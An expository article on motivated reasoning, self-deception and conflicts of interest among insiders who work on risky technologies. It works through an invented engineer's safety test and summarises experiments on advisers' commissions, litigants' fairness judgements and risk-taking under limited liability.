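# Self-deception and motivated reasoning among people who work on transformative technologies

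## What is motivated reasoning, and what else could explain an insider's optimism?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish for one conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Critics often use it to explain optimism among insiders, the people who work on the technology in question. Suppose an engineer works for, and owns shares in, a company that builds a transformative technology (one that could change or endanger whole societies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI). She tells a journalist that the company's product has a one per cent chance of causing a disaster in any given year. Independent reviewers have estimated ten per cent. If the public came to agree with the reviewers, her shares would lose most of their value, and she would have to reconsider how she has spent the last six years.

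Her shares are a reason to question the one per cent estimate, but they do not show that it is wrong. Her wish for a low number may have distorted what she believes. She may believe the number is higher and not tell the journalist. She may have taken the job because she already thought the product was safe, while people who thought otherwise went elsewhere. Or she may know things that the reviewers do not, and be right. The journalist hears the same answer in every case, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

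### Terms

The engineer has a conflict of interest whatever she believes. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a National Academies chapter on medicine, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For the engineer, the primary interest is an accurate estimate and the secondary interest is the value of her shares. She has a conflict whether or not the shares affect her estimate, and according to the chapter, finding one is a judgement about the situation, not the person. Promotion, recognition and favours to friends also count as secondary interests. The chapter explains that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more than other interests do.

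Self-deception goes further. It means coming to hold a convenient belief sincerely, through one's own biased handling of evidence that pointed elsewhere. Philosophers used to model it on lying to another person, and the model leads to two paradoxes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out. A liar knows the truth and the victim does not, so a person who lies to herself would have to believe a thing and its opposite at once. She would also have to carry out a plan to fool herself while unaware of the plan. Some philosophers answer by dividing the mind into a part that deceives and a part that falls for it. Others, of whom Alfred Mele has worked out the fullest account, drop the idea of an inner lie. On Mele's account it is enough for self-deception that:

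- the belief is false;
- the person treated the relevant data in a biased way because of some motive;
- this treatment caused the belief in the normal way;
- the data in her possession supported the opposite conclusion better;
- she was aware of a significant chance that the opposite was true;
- she reached the belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and wrongly took that reasoning to be on the right track.

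No part of the engineer has to know the true figure and hide it. But to accuse her of self-deception, a critic still has to show that her own evidence supported a higher number, which is a claim about the technology as much as about her. An accusation of motivated reasoning doesn't require this, since a person can reason toward the answer she wants and be right. The list also distinguishes self-deception from innocent errors, such as misreading a decimal point, and from wishful thinking. An engineer who has never seen the failure reports and hopes for the best is closer to wishful thinking because, according to Mele, self-deceivers have more evidence against their belief than wishful thinkers do.

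Rationalisation is finding reasons for a conclusion or choice already settled on other grounds. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *A Theory of Rationalization*, proposed that a person rationalises a claim when she believes it, tries to justify it, and comes to accept some justification as her rational grounds, but in fact believes it because of something very different. An engineer might cite her product's backup shutdown system as her reason for believing the product is safe, when she believes it because of her salary. The shutdown system may still work well. In an earlier note, *What is "Rationalization"?* (2007), Schwitzgebel pointed out that someone with a sound justification can still be rationalising. Exposing a rationalisation therefore does not refute the argument.

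### Wanting to be accurate and wanting a particular answer

The standard account of how such wishes work comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. She divided motives into accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. She argued that both work by influencing which beliefs and methods a person brings to the problem. Someone who wants accuracy picks the methods that seem most appropriate, while someone who wants a particular conclusion picks those that seem most likely to produce it.

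The engineer presumably has both goals. She would like to know the true risk, and she would like it to be small.

Kunda argued that people try to be rational even when they want to reach a particular conclusion. They try to build a case for it that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and if they cannot, they give it up, often reluctantly. But their wishes bias how they build the case. The engineer's wish for a low figure affects which considerations about safety she remembers, such as the tests that the product passed and the features that resemble older, safe designs. What she remembers is true, and her inference from it may be reasonable. She does not notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that with a different stake she might have built an equally reasonable case for a high figure. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg, called this the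 "illusion of objectivity". Because of it, an insider's sincere assurance that she has looked at the matter fairly is weak evidence that she has.

The account also implies that a wish has little effect on a belief when the evidence is plain, because there is little to select from. A wish can have far more effect when the belief depends on a long, disputed chain of estimates about a technology that nobody has yet used at scale.

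An accuracy goal does not always reduce bias. People who want to be right put in more effort and pay closer attention, but Kunda noted that this helps only when they have a better method and recognise it as better. An engineer who resolves to be objective but applies the same faulty procedure more carefully may end up more wrong.

In the 1970s, several psychologists argued that apparent cases of motivated reasoning could be explained without a motive. People might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. An engineer who has watched her product work for six years would expect it to keep working even if she owned no shares in the company. Kunda replied that a single motivational process explained many findings that a purely cognitive account could explain only by adding a new assumption for each, and some that it could not explain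 at all. She was more cautious about how the process worked. She granted that the evidence for biased memory search was not conclusive, and that a motive might only lead people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true, after which they would look for confirming instances out of ordinary habit.

### If the belief is distorted

If the engineer's belief follows her wishes, it should change when her stake changes, even if her evidence stays the same. The timing of the incentive is therefore the most useful thing to examine. Suppose her employer pays her partly in shares or options that vest (become hers) after a set time, and her private estimate of the risk falls in the months after a large grant, though no new test results came in. New knowledge could not explain the fall, and neither could her original reasons for taking the job. A fixed habit of mind could not explain it either, because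 it would not change with the value of her shares. *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2016) draws a similar distinction between fixed errors of judgement and motivated beliefs, which it describes as resistant to evidence but responsive to costs, benefits and stakes.

Changes in people's estimates after they join or leave are harder to interpret. A new employee acquires a stake and inside information at about the same time, so a lower estimate of the danger fits distortion and honest learning equally well. If an employee resigns and then gives a higher estimate, the salary and perhaps unvested equity she gave up may have distorted her earlier one. The new estimate may also be distorted, because it helps justify her resignation. Or she may have believed the higher figure all along and now feels free to say so.

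### If she believes otherwise

An engineer who believes the risk is ten per cent but says it is one per cent is lying, and her private conduct may reveal the lie. She might sell her shares as soon as the rules allow, move her family away from the plant, or give a different number in an anonymous survey.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) applied this idea to the American housing bubble in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, asking whether the mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities knew in 2004–2006 that a crash was coming. They took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference and traced each person's home purchases and sales through public records. They compared the managers with stock analysts, who worked at similar firms but did not cover homebuilders, and with lawyers outside real estate. Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold their homes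 or at least avoided buying more. On average, the managers instead bought second homes and swapped their houses for more expensive ones, and their property did significantly worse than that of the comparison groups. This counts against the theory that they knowingly sold bad securities to others, because they lost their own money on housing too.

The inference has gaps. Cheng and colleagues could not see all of the managers' finances, so they could not rule out that some had offset the risk elsewhere, and the homes were not the subprime ones at the centre of the crisis. In Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013), a journalist objected that people who did expect a crash had bought big homes too. People also want houses to live in. Cheng and colleagues had tried to allow for this by focusing on second homes and upgrades, whose timing depends less on family needs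 than that of a first home. However, people may also buy a grand house for status.

Even a clean result would show only that the person is sincere. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who has signs that her business will fail, persuades herself that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. She acts on her belief but is still deceiving herself. The test is even weaker for the engineer, who could think there is a ten per cent chance of disaster and keep her shares because of the ninety per cent chance that it won't happen. Also, if the disaster would make money useless, selling beforehand would gain her nothing.

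### If optimists chose the job

Self-selection is the tendency of people who already think a technology is safe or worthwhile to work on it, and of people who worry about it to stay away or leave. It can make a workforce more optimistic than the public without changing anyone's mind. A low estimate of the risk that predates the job is evidence for self-selection. If the engineer had put the risk at one per cent as a student, and classmates who turned down the same offer had put it at ten, self-selection could explain her optimism without any influence from her shares.

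Choosing between options can also make an individual too optimistic, even if she has no wish to believe anything in particular. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that someone who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances she has overestimated. Suppose three employers are equally good, each worth 10, and an engineer's honest but imperfect estimates are 8, 10 and 12. She joins the one she rated 12 and is now too optimistic about it by 2. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, predicts that people who do not allow for this effect will overrate the option they are going to choose *before* they choose it, which motivated reasoning to justify a past decision would not explain. The overestimate should also grow with the uncertainty and the number of options.

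So an estimate taken before the job offer and another taken a year later are more useful than any number of estimates taken now. But even the first could be biased, because a student who has dreamed of working at the company already has a motive to arrive at a low figure.

### If she knows more and is right

Insiders see test results, design documents and near misses that outsiders do not, so a gap between their estimates does not prove bias. Bénabou similarly warns that people's confidence, measured at one point in time, can be consistent with rational updating on the signals they have received, even when most of them rate themselves above average. If knowledge explains the gap, reviewers who own no shares should move toward the engineer's one per cent after reading the same documents. The engineer should also be able to say which facts lowered her estimate, and to predict smaller events,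 such as the next test results, better than the reviewers can.

Later outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they accumulate slowly for rare disasters. If the engineer's yearly estimate of one per cent is right, the probability of a year without a disaster is 0.99. If the reviewers' estimate of ten per cent is right, it is 0.90. Each quiet year therefore favours the engineer's estimate by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If the years are independent, the factor after ten quiet years is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and it takes about 24 quiet years for the factor to reach ten. A disaster in the first year would favour the reviewers' estimate by a factor of ten. A decade without a disaster is only mild support for the engineer's estimate, though her colleagues may take it as vindication.

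A bad outcome does not prove bias either. Cheng and colleagues allowed that someone who processed all the available information rationally might still have missed the housing bubble. The engineer could know more than the reviewers, reason well and still be wrong.

### Several at once

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. The engineer might have put the risk at five per cent before she applied, while the reviewers put it at ten. A year of reading internal test reports gave her good reasons to lower her estimate to three. After a large share grant she drifted to two, and she told a journalist it was one. Self-selection then accounts for five of the nine points between her and the reviewers, knowledge for two, distortion for one and concealment for one, but the journalist hears only the final figure. The explanations can also compound each other, as Cheng and colleagues observed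 of mortgage lending, where weak incentives to check borrowers would do more damage if lenders also believed that house prices could never fall.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

Kunda ended with the example of people who play down the early symptoms of skin cancer or the dangers of drunken driving, and who may die as a result. A patient who ignores a symptom at least has a strong interest in getting the answer right. That interest is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. In Brunnermeier and Parker's economic model, presented in *Optimal Expectations*, beliefs become less rational when a bias does little damage to the believer's actual outcomes and when it adds much to her expected happiness. Bénabou's model likewise predicts more denial when the consequences are far off. An engineer whose product would mainly harm strangers, decades from now, faces both little personal harm and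 distant consequences. The strangers have no share in the profits and may have had no say in the risk.

The remaining safeguard, correcting an estimate after seeing the outcome, fails when the harm is permanent. A company that underestimates how often its machines break down can revise the figure after complaints and repair bills, but no such correction is possible once an engineered pathogen has spread. The National Academies committee made a similar point in reply to professionals who ask the public to judge their decisions and not their finances. It said that the people competent to judge may be unable to do so "until after the damage has occurred". For such technologies, outsiders have to decide how far to trust the one per cent estimate before they have the most direct evidence about it, which is later outcomes.

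## How does a person reason toward the conclusion that suits them?

Kunda argued that people have to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If so, a wish has to influence their conclusion through many small choices, each with an innocent explanation. In an invented example, the engineer who owns shares in her company is testing her product's backup shutdown system a month before launch. The system has to cut the power within two seconds, and it does so in 37 of 40 trials. In the other three, it seems to take slightly longer, but a technician recalibrated the timing sensor that week and may have made a mistake.

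### From the test result to the belief

The test does not prove that the shutdown system is either faulty or safe. If the engineer asks only whether it has proved a fault, she can answer no and go ahead with the launch, but if she asks whether it has proved the system safe, the launch has to wait.

She then looks for the cause of the slow readings. She opens the sensor's calibration log, which might show that the system isn't at fault, before checking for a worn relay, which would mean that it is. People often look where they expect good news. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016), a review of research on beliefs that people value for reasons other than accuracy, cites a study of investors who looked up their portfolios much more often on days when the market was up.

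She sees in the log that the technician skipped a step, and she stops looking. If the log had been in order, she would have gone on to check the relay. Choosing when to stop can mislead even if every observation is genuine. Suppose the sensor was fine and the system really is slow in 7.5 per cent of trials. She repeats the test in batches of ten and stops at the first batch without a slow shutdown. A single batch has a 46 per cent chance of having no slow shutdowns (0.925¹⁰). If she runs up to three batches, she has an 84 per cent chance of getting such a batch, and when she does, she can truthfully report ten successes out of ten.

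She also checks the sensor's readings for the three slow trials but not for the 37 fast ones, although the same sensor timed them all and could have recorded a slow shutdown as a fast one. Experiments on whether people discount bad news have had mixed results. In a study that Bénabou and Tirole describe, college students learned the true average earnings of graduates. Students who had underestimated the average raised their forecast of their own earnings by $347 for every $1,000 of error, while those who had overestimated it lowered theirs by only $159. However, Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) lists three studies that found evidence of a stronger response to good news and five that did not.

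Three slow shutdowns in 40 trials are hard to judge without a comparison. If last year's prototype was slow in eight of 40 trials and similar systems already in service are slow once in a thousand, the new system is a clear improvement on the prototype but slow 75 times as often as the systems in service. Both comparisons are accurate, and she can choose which to put in her summary. Her standard can also drift. Bénabou and Tirole quote an investigation of the space shuttle accidents which found that engineers and managers had come to treat worsening anomalies as normal.

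Two months later, a colleague asks how the test went, and the engineer remembers that the sensor was off and that the system passed. Memory seems to favour pleasant versions of events. In an experiment by Chew, Huang and Zhao, which Bénabou describes, 621 people answered four questions from an intelligence test. Two months later they saw the questions again, with the answers, and earned a dollar each time they correctly recalled how they had done. Misremembering a wrong answer as correct was six times as likely as the reverse. The experimenters also included two questions that nobody had seen before, and 56 per cent of people "remembered" answering these correctly, while 9 per cent "remembered" answering them incorrectly.

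Finally, she never runs some tests. Relays may stick in cold weather, but she does not order a cold-weather trial, and nobody who reads her file will notice that the result is missing. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, similarly refuse a test that is free, accurate and anonymous. In the laboratory, people who had come to expect a low rank for intelligence or looks were willing to pay not to learn their rank.

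These seven choices can have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. If each makes the odds of a serious fault look ten per cent lower, together they cut the apparent odds by about half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and an honest estimate of 20 per cent falls to about 11 per cent. Thaler considers the evidence more consistent for avoiding information and for selective memory than for the way people interpret new information.

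The engineer can also create evidence for herself through her own behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole call this self-signalling, in which a person makes a choice and later treats it as impartial evidence of what she knew or felt. Their example is people who push through their symptoms partly to prove to themselves that they are well. An engineer who buys more shares after the test may later take the purchase as a sign that she had good grounds for confidence. This makes private conduct an even weaker test of belief, because the purchase may have helped create the belief it seems to reveal.

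### The comfort and the cost of a wrong belief

In 1982, the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's choices, could explain why people might unconsciously adopt a false belief even though it leads to bad decisions. According to FEE's *Cognitive Dissonance Explains Certain Economic Behaviors*, they argued that workers take dangerous jobs for the higher wages and then relieve the discomfort by coming to believe that the jobs are not dangerous. This belief makes the working day easier, but it also leads them not to buy available safety equipment, which leaves them less protected if there is an accident.

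Bénabou and Tirole describe a general trade-off between the accuracy and desirability of beliefs. In their model, a person receives good or bad news, forms a belief from it, and later finds out the truth. If she accepts bad news, she makes better decisions but has to live with grim prospects in the meantime. If she plays it down, she feels better, or works harder, until she faces the consequences of her mistakes. People usually make this trade-off implicitly and don't have to calculate it.

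A much simpler model, given here only as an illustration, shows how the two sides interact. Suppose a person lowers her estimate of a risk by an amount d. The lower estimate brings her comfort worth kd, where k measures how much she wants the risk to be small. It also leads to worse decisions, which cost her (m/2)d², where m measures how much her own errors hurt her. The cost grows with the square of d because a slightly wrong estimate rarely changes a decision, while a very wrong one often does. Her net benefit is:

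kd − (m/2)d²

Comfort minus cost is greatest when one more unit of distortion adds as much cost as comfort. If d is the amount of distortion, k the comfort that one more unit adds, and md the cost it adds, this happens when k = md, or d = k/m. With k = 1 and m = 20, d is 0.05, and an undistorted estimate of 20 per cent falls to 15 per cent. With m = 10, d is 0.10, and the estimate falls to 10 per cent.

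The value of m depends on who suffers from the error and on whether the person's judgement affects what happens. Suppose that a wrong estimate, if acted upon, does total damage of (M/2)d² to everyone, with M = 1,000. The engineer suffers only a share of that damage, and there is only some chance that her opinion decides whether the product launches. Her m is then M multiplied by the share and by the chance. With k = 1 and a true risk of 20 per cent, the results are:

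| Her share of the damage | Chance that her opinion decides the launch | m | Her estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 19.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 20 | 15% |
| 5% | 20% | 10 | 10% |

In the bottom row, she gains 0.10 in comfort from the distortion and loses 0.05, for a net gain of 0.05. The expected loss to everyone else is 0.95.

Bénabou and Tirole point out that one voter's mistaken opinion almost never changes the result, and that such mistakes affect policy only if most voters err in the same direction. Employees of a company may well err in the same direction, because they often own the same shares and because, in Bénabou's model of shared denial, one person's refusal to face bad news can make colleagues more likely to refuse too.

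The other term, k, should rise with the size of the stake, especially when the person cannot easily sell it. Bénabou and Tirole's examples include housing and specialised skills, and an engineer's unvested shares would also qualify. They also describe a trap in which someone who has persuaded herself that an asset will pay off wants to acquire more of it, which gives her a stronger reason to stay persuaded.

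The simple model has two limitations. It implies some distortion whenever k is above zero, because a very small error does almost no harm. It also sets no bound on what a person can make herself believe, whereas clear evidence leaves her little room to distort it.

Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2021), in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*, showed people in a Berlin laboratory a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, too briefly to count them. An investment would succeed if there were more red dots than blue. Participants estimated the chance of success and then chose how much of €8 to invest. Sometimes they bore the whole loss if the investment failed. At other times they bore a quarter of it, and either another participant or nobody bore the rest.

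Investors put the chance of success about 4.5 percentage points higher when somebody else stood to lose than when they bore the whole loss themselves, even though the grids were equally informative. Their estimates did not change significantly when they bore a quarter of the loss and nobody else was hurt. So a smaller personal loss was not enough to distort beliefs, although the simple model predicts that it would be if k stays the same. Harm to others seems to raise k as well as lower m, because it gives investors something to justify, and a person who wants to think well of herself then gains more from believing that the risk is small.

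Participants also invested more when a failure would hurt someone else than when it would hurt nobody. When the experimenters told them the odds, so that they could not misjudge them, they instead invested less if someone else stood to lose. The effect on beliefs was only a few points and the stakes were a few euros, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the distortion would be for someone with a fortune in shares.

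### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

Self-deception may have benefits besides comfort. In 2011, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved the capacity to deceive themselves because it helped them deceive others. A liar has to keep the truth in mind while hiding it, and may give herself away. Someone who believes her own claim avoids both problems, and can plead honest error if others discover the claim is false. On this view, an engineer who has to reassure investors or a regulator about the shutdown test would be more convincing if she had reassured herself first.

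Commentators raised two objections to the argument. Egan (2011) replied that self-deception is so useful to the person who practises it that it may have evolved for that reason alone, without any audience. Gangestad (2011), in *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework*, pointed out that audiences evolve too. If people gained by believing their own exaggerations, natural selection should have favoured listeners who could resist those exaggerations, and the theory had not explicitly addressed this.

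Bénabou describes a test of the idea by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and paid them to estimate accurately whether they had come in the top two of their group. Some knew they would later face an interviewer who was paid for picking out high performers, and that they would benefit from being picked. The people expecting an interview were about 50 per cent more confident than the rest. Everyone then received unreliable feedback. Confidence fell in both groups, but much less among those expecting an interview, who ended up more than twice as confident as the others.

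Errors in the feedback had made some contestants more confident than their scores justified, and this confidence led interviewers to rate them more highly. When the interviewers had taken a short course in lie detection, this advantage disappeared and actual performance mattered most, which fits Gangestad's point that audiences can learn to resist.

The experiment supports the claim that people inflate their opinion of themselves before they have to persuade someone, but it cannot show why the capacity to do this evolved. It also does not fully rule out comfort as a motive, since the contestants had more to gain from being good at the test and so more reason to enjoy believing they were.

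### When extra scrutiny is reasonable

Much of what the engineer did with her test result could also be sound reasoning. Suppose she has watched the shutdown system work a thousand times. Before the test, she put the chance of a real fault at 1 per cent and the chance that the technician had miscalibrated the sensor at 10 per cent. If each is equally likely to produce three slow readings, and nothing else would, a miscalibrated sensor is still ten times as likely as a real fault. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she should now put the chance of a real fault at about 9 per cent. A colleague who joined last week, and who gave each explanation a 10 per cent chance before the test, should put the chance of a real fault at about 50 per cent.

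The engineer is right to check the sensor before she takes the relay apart, and to examine a slow reading more closely than a fast one because it is more surprising. She would have reason to do both even if she owned no shares. But her low starting estimate may come from earlier wishes. That is hard to detect because people who are confident because they want to be respond to new information much like people who are confident because of what they know (Little and Nunnari, 2025, *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*).

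Many of the classic experiments have a serious problem, because their results can also be explained without motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticised two common designs in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but change its conclusion, so that some people read a welcome result and others an unwelcome one. In the other, they present the same information but attribute it to a friendly or a hostile political party. If people rate the unwelcome version as weaker, researchers often conclude that a wish has affected their reasoning. But changing the conclusion also changes how surprising the study is, and changing the source also changes how trustworthy the information seems. Either could lower the rating of someone who only wants to be accurate.

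Researchers would have had the same difficulty if they had given two groups of engineers the same shutdown test with opposite results. The objection shows that these designs cannot measure how common motivated reasoning is, not that it is rare.

### Designs that isolate the wish

Thaler gave people messages from which an unbiased reasoner would learn nothing. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws. For each question, they gave a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their figure, and had to judge whether the message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

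By their own account, "higher" and "lower" were equally likely to be true, so a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to send either message. The message therefore gave them no information about the source. Thaler's model expresses this as a sum:

log-odds that the source is truthful = prior log-odds + weight of the evidence + φ × (pull of the wish)

In Thaler's design, the evidence has zero weight. If φ, a person's susceptibility to motive, is also zero, she should trust both messages equally. But participants thought messages favourable to their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect was significant on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler replicated his findings a year later with a new sample. Strong prior beliefs cannot explain the gap, because he tailored each message to each participant's beliefs.

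Little and Nunnari objected that real information seldom comes in this form, and designed a test for more ordinary information. The order in which an unbiased reasoner learns things should not affect her final belief. In their test, some people learn which answer suits them before they read the evidence, and others learn it afterwards. Wanting that answer to be true can affect only how the first group reads the evidence. Everyone ends up with the same information, so a difference between the groups' final beliefs is a sign of motivated reading.

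In Little and Nunnari's first study, people read reasons for and against real American ballot proposals and learned, either before or after reading, which party's supporters favoured the proposals. The order made no detectable difference. In their second study, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the material, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those assigned to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 per cent.

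Only the difference between 7 and 12 per cent points to biased reading. The 7 per cent must have another source, such as composing an argument. Little and Nunnari found only suggestive evidence about what happened during the reading. People who knew their side did not remember favourable points significantly better, although their opinions did begin to shift as they read.

The null result for party loyalty fits poorly with Thaler's finding, and may mean that a preference for welcome news influences people less when they have real arguments to consider. The result for arguing is closer to the engineer's situation. If it carries over to technical work, the person who has to defend the shutdown system at a launch review is more likely to misread the test than a colleague who only has to evaluate it, even if both own shares.

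The same design could test the effect of money. Researchers could give engineers the same test file and tell them they will receive a bonus if the product launches, half before they read the file and half afterwards. Random assignment would rule out differences in prior beliefs, inside knowledge and self-selection. Experiments with advisers who earn commissions have already varied the timing in this way.

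Little and Nunnari's design fixes what people read, so it cannot detect a bias in what they look for. But the engineer chose when to stop repeating the test and whether to run it in the cold. To study those decisions, experimenters would have to let engineers order their own trials, then check whether those who already knew about the bonus ordered fewer of the trials most likely to fail.

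## Does money change what people believe, or only what they say?

An adviser who earns a commission on one of two investments may recommend it even though she knows the other is better. Or the commission may have biased her comparison, so that she believes the one she recommends is better. The client hears the same advice either way. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) separated the two possibilities by varying when advisers learned about the commission.

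### A dollar before or after

Each adviser had to recommend investment A or investment B, and earned $1 for recommending A. Some advisers learned about the dollar before they compared the investments, and others learned about it after comparing them but before making their recommendation. When they gave their advice, everyone had the same information and the same reason to favour A.

The investments were lotteries, and a choice between lotteries often depends on how much risk a person is willing to take. In a made-up example, a coin toss decides whether A pays $4 or $6 and whether B pays $1 or $12. B pays more on average ($6.50 against $5), but A never pays less than $4. An adviser who wants to recommend A can tell herself that her client would hate to end up with $1.

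Of the advisers who learned about the dollar first, over 60 per cent recommended A, compared with 33 per cent of those who learned about it last. In another comparison, the figures were 53 and 25 per cent.

An adviser who cares only about money should recommend A no matter when she learns about the dollar. Plain greed would therefore raise recommendations of A equally in both groups, so it cannot explain a gap of more than 25 percentage points. As in Little and Nunnari's test, only the early group's motive could affect how they compared the options. The others had already formed a view, and those who preferred B would have had to knowingly contradict it to earn the dollar. Most of them seem to have been unwilling to do that.

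Gneezy and colleagues ran another version of the experiment, which suggests that the gap did not arise just because people dislike changing their minds. On that explanation, an adviser who had settled on B might stick with it to save effort, while one who had no view yet could simply take the dollar. In this version A was plainly worse, as it would be in the invented example if B paid $5 or $12. About 30 per cent of advisers recommended A, whether they had learned about the dollar first or last. If the early group had simply been taking the dollar, more of them than of the late group should have recommended A here too. The commission seems to have changed people's advice mainly when they could find a respectable reason for recommending A, which fits Kunda's claim that people give up a conclusion they cannot justify.

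The 30 per cent of advisers who recommended a clearly worse investment were either after the money or careless, so that figure is a rough estimate of how many needed no excuse. In the first comparison, roughly another 30 per cent recommended A only when they learned about the dollar early and the choice was close. The split is approximate because some advisers may honestly prefer A when neither investment is clearly better.

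### Judgements with a reward for accuracy

Recommendations are statements to someone else, so a more direct test of what people believe is to ask for their private judgements and give them a reason to get it right. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared the public statements and private judgements of people affiliated with someone who had an interest in the answer. People leaned towards that person's side, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If they had only been shading their public statements, their private judgements should have been more balanced. Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

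Auditors are in a similar position, because they check a company's accounts for investors but the company pays them. After a series of American financial scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They called this moral seduction theory. If this theory is right, asking auditors to declare their honesty will achieve little, because a biased auditor can sincerely sign such a declaration.

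However, an affiliation involves more than money. People may favour their own side out of loyalty, or because they have spent longer thinking about its arguments. The results are good evidence that a role with a stake in the outcome can distort private judgement, but they do not show how much of the distortion comes from the fee.

An older experiment on lawsuits also varied what people knew before they looked at the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both knew that they had identical information, and that a Texas judge had used the same materials to decide how much, if anything, the motorcyclist should receive.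 Before negotiating, each said what they thought was a fair settlement. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony and others afterwards.

Pairs who knew their roles while reading were less likely to settle. This is evidence about beliefs because failing to settle is expensive. In one study of asbestos suits, plaintiffs ended up with only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent. A negotiator who knows her case is weak can bluff for a while and then accept a reasonable offer, but one who believes in her case may turn the offer down. Bluffing could also cause some failures, but both groups had the same reasons to bluff, so it does not explain why pairs who learned their roles early failed more often.

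Earlier research had found that pairs with more biased judgements settled less often, but the bias might not have been the cause. Stubborn people, for example, might be both more biased and harder to negotiate with. Changing the timing addressed this problem, and *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997), a later paper from the same research programme, cites the result as evidence that the bias caused the failures to settle.

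Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles in advance, but the effect was much smaller. The direction of the original result therefore looks more reliable than its size.

### How much of the extra risk comes from belief?

Commissions and roles can change what people do by changing what they believe, and they can also change it directly. Researchers can estimate both effects from the Berlin experiment by Bosch-Rosa and colleagues, because participants estimated their chance of success and chose how much of their €8 to invest. If the investment succeeded, they earned 75 cents for every euro invested. If it failed, they lost the whole euro, except in the versions where others could be harmed. In those, they lost a quarter of it and other participants lost the rest.

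These rules gave investors a reason to take more risk even if they saw the odds accurately. If p is the chance of success, the average gain on each euro is:

- 0.75p − (1 − p) when the investor bears the whole loss;
- 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) when she bears a quarter of it.

The first is positive only when p is above about 57 per cent, and the second whenever p is above 25 per cent. Suppose an investor honestly puts the chance of success at 40 per cent. If she bears the whole loss, she expects to lose 30 cents on each euro. If she bears a quarter of it, she expects to gain 15 cents, while someone else loses 45 cents on average. She could therefore invest out of selfishness, without overestimating the odds.

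The analysis covered 125 investors, who each made 30 decisions. When one other participant bore most of the loss, they invested an extra 13 per cent or so of their €8, compared with when they bore it all themselves. When the loss was spread across all the participants who could be harmed, the increase was about 11 per cent of the €8. The difference between these two versions was not statistically significant, so the results don't show that spreading the loss made it easier to ignore.

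Bosch-Rosa and colleagues used the number of red dots on the screen to estimate how much of the extra investment came from optimism. More red dots made people more confident under every set of rules, so the researchers could measure how investment responded to a change in confidence. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised investment by about 1.1 per cent of the €8. Putting other people at risk raised confidence by about 3.7 points on average, which accounts for about 4 of the roughly 12 points of extra investment. The other 8 came from effects other than a change in belief, such as the smaller personal loss.

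On this estimate, about a third of the extra risk-taking came from distorted beliefs. The estimate is valid only if the dots affected investment solely by changing people's beliefs about the odds. But it suggests that even a single decision by one person can be driven partly by what she believes and partly by the money.

In some sessions, participants could also earn up to €2 in each version for accurate estimates. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues detected no difference between these estimates and those from sessions without the reward. This supports the view that investors believed the figures they gave, although €2 is a small incentive to be honest.

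### What mortgage managers did with their own money

Unlike these participants, the American mortgage managers whom Cheng and colleagues studied had careers at stake. They also had professional knowledge of the market that later collapsed. What such people said at the time is a poor guide to what they believed. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG said on an earnings call that it was hard to imagine losing even a dollar on certain mortgage deals. He may have believed it, but he also had investors to reassure. In 2005, two years before the crash, a trader joked about a bubble in a song parody, later evidence in a lawsuit, about carrying on "even if the housing bubble looms".

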